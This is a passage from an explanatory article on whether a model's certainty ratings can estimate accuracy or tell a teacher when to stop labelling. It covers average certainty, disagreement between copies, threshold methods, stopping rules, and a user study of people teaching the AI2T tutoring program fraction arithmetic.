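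At the 40% split, however, the model with the best guarantee had about double the true error of the PAC-Bayes model, because it had trained on fewer than half the examples. A teacher with 30 labels therefore has to choose between a more accurate program and a stronger guarantee for a less accurate one. Ordinary users would also get weaker PAC-Bayes bounds, since they don't have 80,000 similar tasks to train on.

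### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples resemble future inputs. Conformal prediction and Venn–Abers need the old and new examples to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The accuracy bounds need independent random draws from the same source. PAC-Bayes also requires the user to choose *P* without looking at the examples used to compute the bound.

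Teaching usually breaks these assumptions. A teacher picks instructive problems, and in the AI2T simulations the program picked the problems it was least certain about. If the calibration problems are easier than future ones, coverage will fall below the target, and no formula applied to the scores can detect the shortfall. If the teacher mislabels some examples, the guarantees apply to agreement with the teacher's labels rather than with the truth. When all the rules in a version space agree on an answer, it is guaranteed to be correct even if the examples weren't chosen at random, provided the labels are correct and the candidates include a true rule.

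Even when their assumptions hold, none of these methods guarantees that certainty will rise and fall with accuracy as each example is added. Conformal prediction with a 90% target keeps coverage near 90% on average, whether the model performs at chance or is highly accurate. The share of inputs that get a single label may rise as the model learns, but it also changes whenever a new calibration example shifts the threshold.

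The other numbers can also change without the model learning anything. If a model with a 90% certainty on every input gets 18 of 20 calibration examples right and then gets a 21st wrong, temperature scaling lowers every certainty to 86%. If it gets 18 of 18 test cases right and then gets a 19th right, the bound on its error rate falls from 12.0% to 11.4%. If the teacher retrained the model between a perfect test of 18 cases and a perfect test of 19, the guaranteed accuracy would rise from 88.0% to 88.6%, even if the true accuracy had fallen from 98% to 90%.

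## Can certainty replace a held-out test, or tell a teacher when to stop?

A teacher with 30 labelled steps can often generate thousands of unlabelled ones, and the program can rate its certainty on each. If the ratings are calibrated, their average is a better estimate of accuracy than a test on 30 labels. But 30 labels are too few to tell whether the ratings are calibrated. High certainty is therefore only weak evidence that it's time to stop teaching, though low certainty is still a good reason to continue.

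### Average certainty as an estimate of accuracy

Let *c* be the certainty of a prediction, and let *r* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, the average of *r* among predictions with certainty *c* is *c*. Averaging over all inputs then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]\big]=\mathbb{E}[c]$$

The left side is the model's accuracy. The right side is its average certainty, which requires no labels.

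Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove this result and add an error bar. They treat each prediction as a coin flip with its own chance of success. If the flips are independent, the number of right predictions among *n* has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(1-c_i)}$$

Suppose a program assigns a certainty of 95% to each of 60 unlabelled steps and 70% to each of another 40. The average is 85% and the standard deviation is 3.4 steps, so the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%. In simulations with calibrated certainties, such intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

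Now suppose the program is over-confident, so that it is right on only 80% of the steps it rates at 95%, and on 60% of those it rates at 70%. Its accuracy is 72%, but the estimate is still 85%. With 10,000 steps in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 84.3% and 85.7%, so more unlabelled data would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

A tutoring program rates only the steps it proposes, so its ratings don't reflect correct steps it never proposes. Average certainty also describes single steps, while a teacher cares about whole problems. If a calibrated program averages 98% certainty per step on ten-step problems, the share of problems it gets entirely right could be from 80%, if each error falls in a different problem, to 98%, if the errors are concentrated in as few problems as possible.

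Kivimäki and colleagues tested average certainty as an estimate of accuracy on seven kinds of model, including random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM. They trained each model on 100,000 simulated examples with two features and estimated its accuracy on batches of 500. Then they raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60%. For XGBoost and LightGBM, the estimate was off by about one point on average, even without recalibration, which is unavoidable because accuracy on 500 inputs varies by about that much by chance. For random forests, the average error was between 2.4 and 5.7 points, and recalibrating on 25,000 extra examples reduced it to between 0.9 and 2.9.

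Logistic regression did much worse when the true boundary between the classes was a circle, which it can't represent. As the hard inputs became more common, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, while its average certainty stayed near 80%. Across all the models, the error of the recalibrated estimate was strongly correlated with the calibration error (0.98 and 0.99 in the two sets of tests). Estimating accuracy this way is therefore about as hard as calibrating the model, which a teacher with 30 labels can't do reliably.

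### Starting from a known accuracy

If a model is over-confident by a constant amount, that amount cancels out when we compare two averages. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use this to estimate how a trained model will do on a new kind of input. They start from its accuracy on an old labelled test set and add the change in average certainty:

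$$\text{estimated accuracy}=A_{\text{old}}+\left(\bar C_{\text{new}}-\bar C_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Suppose a model was 80% accurate and 90% certain on the old inputs and is 78% certain on the new ones. Its certainty has dropped 12 points, so its estimated accuracy on the new inputs is 68%.

Guillory and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, using new images such as sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave estimates that were off by 23 points on average. Average certainty was off by 9.2 points and the difference method by 7.2. A regression fitted to the model's results on artificially corrupted images reduced the error to 5.0, but it needs labels for those images. On photographs that other researchers had chosen because such networks misclassify them, even the regression was off by 39 points.

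The difference method does better than average certainty as long as a model's over-confidence hasn't changed sign or fallen by more than half. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it must do worse whenever over-confidence shrinks. If the true accuracy on the new inputs in the example is 70%, over-confidence has shrunk from 10 points to 8, but the difference method is off by 2 points and average certainty by 8. When a model has few training examples, adding one can easily make its over-confidence change sign or fall by more than half.

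### Counting the inputs above a threshold

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduce average thresholded confidence, a method that uses certainty only to rank inputs. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 labelled test inputs right. The method puts a threshold just below the 80th highest certainty, so that the share of inputs above it equals the accuracy. If 700 of 1,000 new inputs are above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new inputs is 70%.

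With two classes, stretching all the log-odds by the same factor doesn't change which inputs pass a threshold set on the stretched scores, so this kind of over-confidence does no harm. But the threshold is set using a labelled test, and the test's error bar, about 11 points with 30 labels, carries over to the estimate. The threshold also applies only to the model it was set for. If the teacher adds an example and the retrained program just becomes more certain of everything, more inputs pass the old threshold and the estimate rises, even though the program's accuracy hasn't changed.

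### Disagreement between two trained copies

Another approach is to train the same kind of model twice and measure how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this disagreement rate is close to the error rate, even when the copies learn from the same data and differ only in their random choices.

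They explain the match by calibration. Suppose a share *p* of all possible copies would label an input positive. Two copies picked at random disagree with probability

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

If *p* is calibrated, the input is positive with probability *p*. A random copy is wrong if it predicts negative for a positive input or positive for a negative one, so its probability of error is also 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 90%, both probabilities are 18%.

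In the test where Jiang and colleagues used the least data, networks learned from 2,000 photographs in ten classes, and some got at least half of the test images wrong. For copies trained on the same photographs, the error rate was usually within 30% of the disagreement rate, so a disagreement rate of 40% usually meant an error rate of roughly 28% to 52%. This is accurate enough to identify a poor model, but too imprecise to judge whether the last few examples helped.

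Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. It guarantees that the disagreement rate matches the error rate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the inputs in question, and checking that requires labels for them. They also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so the method has the same weakness as average certainty. In their experiments, ensembles were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, which is where a user most needs the estimate. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper. The objection removes the guarantee, but the two rates were still close on many datasets.

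Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* that a second model often repeats the first one's errors, so agreement between the two overstates accuracy. They train an ensemble, find the inputs on which it disagrees with the original model, and give those inputs new provisional labels. They then train another ensemble on the enlarged data to find more errors, and repeat. On a set of wildlife photographs, one version reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. But the method assumes that the ensemble is nearly always right where the original model is right. Chen and colleagues justify this by supposing that the training set is large for the kind of model used, and a set of thirty examples rarely is.

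Garg and colleagues compared four of these methods. The table shows each estimate's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on labelled data from the original source.

| New inputs | Average certainty | Difference in certainty | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
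| Digits from other sources | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| New kinds of object within 26 familiar classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method did best in every row, but it was still off by 18 points when the new inputs contained unfamiliar objects. In the simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, it was usually worse than average certainty. For XGBoost under the largest change in inputs, the threshold method was off by 2.5 to 6.2 points, while average certainty was off by about one.

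Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every possible change in the data, because the same unlabelled inputs can have different labels. With few examples, this problem arises even if the data don't change. In the earlier case with three features, the rules "*a*" and "*a* and *b*" both fit the first two examples. If the program uses "*a*", its accuracy over the eight possible inputs is 100% if "*a*" is the true rule and 75% if "*a* and *b*" is. An estimate based only on the two labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs must be the same in both cases.

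### The same estimates with six to twenty examples

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from large training sets. Guillory, Garg and their colleagues used image and text collections with tens of thousands of training examples or more, and Jiang and colleagues used at least 2,000 examples. For smaller sets, we can use the earlier case with one decisive feature and 400 irrelevant ones, where the learner picks at random from the rules that fit. The table uses Laplace's rule for certainty. The difference method starts from the true accuracy in the row above, which a teacher wouldn't normally know. The first two agreement figures are approximate.

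| Training examples | True accuracy | Average certainty | Difference method | Agreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 80% | – | 63% |
| 10 | 62% | 86% | 58% | 67% |
| 20 | 96% | 92% | 68% | 96% |

The difference method does well from six examples to ten, when over-confidence hardly changes, but fails from ten to twenty, when certainty goes from 24 points above accuracy to 4 points below it. The threshold method can't be used here because a single rule gives every input the same certainty, so the share above any threshold is either 0% or 100%.

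Agreement gives the best estimate of accuracy because it depends on how many other rules fit the examples. After six examples, the estimate is still too high. Most of the rules that fit at that point require two irrelevant features at once. Each of these rules labels three-quarters of inputs negative, so two wrong rules often agree.

Estimating accuracy from how often two copies of a model agree works only if the copies make different random choices. XGBoost with its default settings makes none, so its copies always agree and the estimated accuracy is 100% however bad the model is. STAND doesn't break ties at random either.

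Developers could instead learn from other tasks how wrong an accuracy estimate is likely to be. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2020) tested this with logistic regression and random forests on tables of data. Elder, Arnold and colleagues estimated accuracy by averaging corrected certainties, then trained a separate model to predict the error of that estimate. They trained it on other datasets, in which they had deliberately made the training data differ from the later data. Its intervals were better than those of all four simpler methods they tried. The makers of a tutoring program could record how far average certainty was from accuracy after 10 or 20 problems on tasks where they have plenty of labels, then use that gap to correct the estimate on a new task. The correction would help a teacher only if the new task resembled the earlier ones.

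### Learning curves

A teacher deciding whether to add more examples also needs to know how much they would help. Extending the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, can suggest an answer. People often assume that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by the same proportion.

Suppose a program gets 6 of 30 test cases wrong after 10 training examples and 3 wrong after 20. Doubling the examples halved the error rate from 20% to 10%, so if the next doubling does the same, the forecast for 40 examples is 5%. If the counts had been 5 and 4, the forecast would be 10.7%, and with 7 and 2 it would be 1.9%. One changed answer in each test moves the forecast by several points, and chance could easily cause that change in tests this small. The forecast also requires the labelled test set that the teacher was trying to avoid.

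### Rules for when to stop labelling

Stopping rules from active learning don't need a labelled test set. Vlachos's rule is to stop when average certainty on a large unlabelled set falls, and a simpler variant is to stop when certainty levels off.

Certainty can level off even if the program hasn't learned the task. In a leaf where every example is positive, Laplace's rule gives 92.9% after 12 examples and 93.3% after 13. A teacher who stops at the first rise of less than half a point will always stop after 13 examples in such a leaf, even if the program has picked an irrelevant feature. A teacher who instead waits for certainty to fall could stop just as STAND discovers an exception.

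The rule based on agreement between successive models comes from Michael Bloodgood and K. Vijay-Shanker, who proposed it in 2009. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is much more common. If two models each label 95% of steps "correct" but choose those steps independently, they agree on 90.5% of all steps, and kappa is 0. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker stop when kappa averages at least 0.99 over several recent rounds.

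High agreement limits how much accuracy can have changed. If two models make the same prediction on 99% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most one point. But small gains can add up. Suppose each new example corrects half a percent of the predictions. With balanced classes, successive models have a kappa of 0.99, which meets the stopping rule, even though 40 more examples would raise accuracy by 20 points. A teacher who adds one example at a time is more likely to have this problem than researchers who add labels in large batches.

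Predictions are also stable when a program hasn't started to learn. XGBoost's default settings allow no splits before the eighth example in a balanced set, so a rule based on agreement would stop at 50% accuracy.

Agreement was the better guide in the tests by Kurlandski and Bloodgood, but either kind of rule can stop training too early if the examples so far don't include a rare exception. Suppose a program has learned everything except a case that comes up in 5% of problems. A random set of ten problems will omit that case 60% of the time, and a set of twenty will omit it 36% of the time. Until the case comes up, the program makes no visible mistakes and nothing causes its predictions to change. The teacher needs 59 random problems to have a 95% chance of seeing the case at least once. Choosing the problems with the lowest certainty can shorten the search, but not if the program assigns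 100% certainty to its prediction on the exception, as STAND can.

### What teachers did with the ratings

Weitekamp and colleagues ran two studies in which people taught AI2T multi-column addition and then fraction arithmetic. Each participant stopped when they believed the program would handle any new problem correctly. The researchers then measured its completeness, the strict form of accuracy from the simulations, on 100 held-out problems. They never pointed out the certainty ratings, to see whether people would notice and use them.

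In the first study, the ratings appeared only as labels in a diagram of possible solutions. None of the ten participants mentioned the ratings, and those the researchers asked said they hadn't noticed them. Three of the ten reached 100% completeness on a simplified form of addition. Eight went on to fractions, and two of them reached 100% completeness on that task.

For the second study, Weitekamp and colleagues added a panel that listed each proposed step with its rating. Eight of ten new participants reached 100% on ordinary addition, and five did on fractions. These results don't establish that the ratings caused the improvement, because the researchers had also given the program the ability to learn the order of steps, simplified the diagram and recruited different people, and they didn't randomly assign participants to versions.

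Comparing participants within the second study avoids some of these problems. Five said they had noticed the ratings, and four of those five said they had considered the ratings when deciding whether to stop. The table lists the results for fractions by the number of problems taught.

| Fractions problems taught | Completeness on fractions | Used the ratings to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100% | No, but noticed them |
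| 20 | 100% | No |
| 18 | 100% | Yes |
| 18 | 100% | Yes |
| 16 | 96.3% | No |
| 14 | 100% | Yes |
| 14 | 38.7% | No |
| 13 | 88.5% | Yes |
| 10 | 98.9% | No |
| 9 | 40.2% | No |

The five people who reached 100% on fractions had also reached 100% on addition. They included three of the four who used the ratings and two of the six who didn't. If the ratings made no difference, a split at least this favourable to using them would occur 26% of the time. The people who used the ratings may also have been more careful teachers to begin with.

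The ratings didn't clearly make people teach for longer either. Those who used them taught an average of 15.8 fractions problems, compared with 15.0 for the others. Success was more clearly linked to the number of problems taught than to use of the ratings. All four participants who taught at least 18 problems reached 100%, while only one of the other six did. That cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so it is only a hint, but an instruction to teach twenty problems might have helped as much as the ratings.

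The best evidence that the ratings can help is one participant's account. This participant said they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" if not for low ratings on problems the program already seemed able to solve. They later reached 100% on both tasks. The others who used the ratings also described a low one as a sign that the program needed more practice on similar problems.

The one person who used the ratings and still fell short stopped after 13 fractions problems. This participant knew that the program had recently begun to learn from fewer examples, which Weitekamp and colleagues suggest may have led them to underestimate how much teaching it needed. The researchers add that people who took any rating below 100% as a sign of incomplete learning taught enough problems. They also argue that productive monotonicity in the simulations shows that the ratings reflect learning,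 so trained users could rely on them to estimate accuracy. But productive monotonicity measures only the direction of changes in the ratings, and a teacher deciding when to stop needs to know whether a rating of 100% is right.

The two lowest scores on fractions, 38.7% and 40.2%, had a different cause. Both participants made mistakes while teaching and didn't manage to correct them. A program can be highly certain of a wrong step it learned from its teacher, and more examples with the same mistake will make it more certain.
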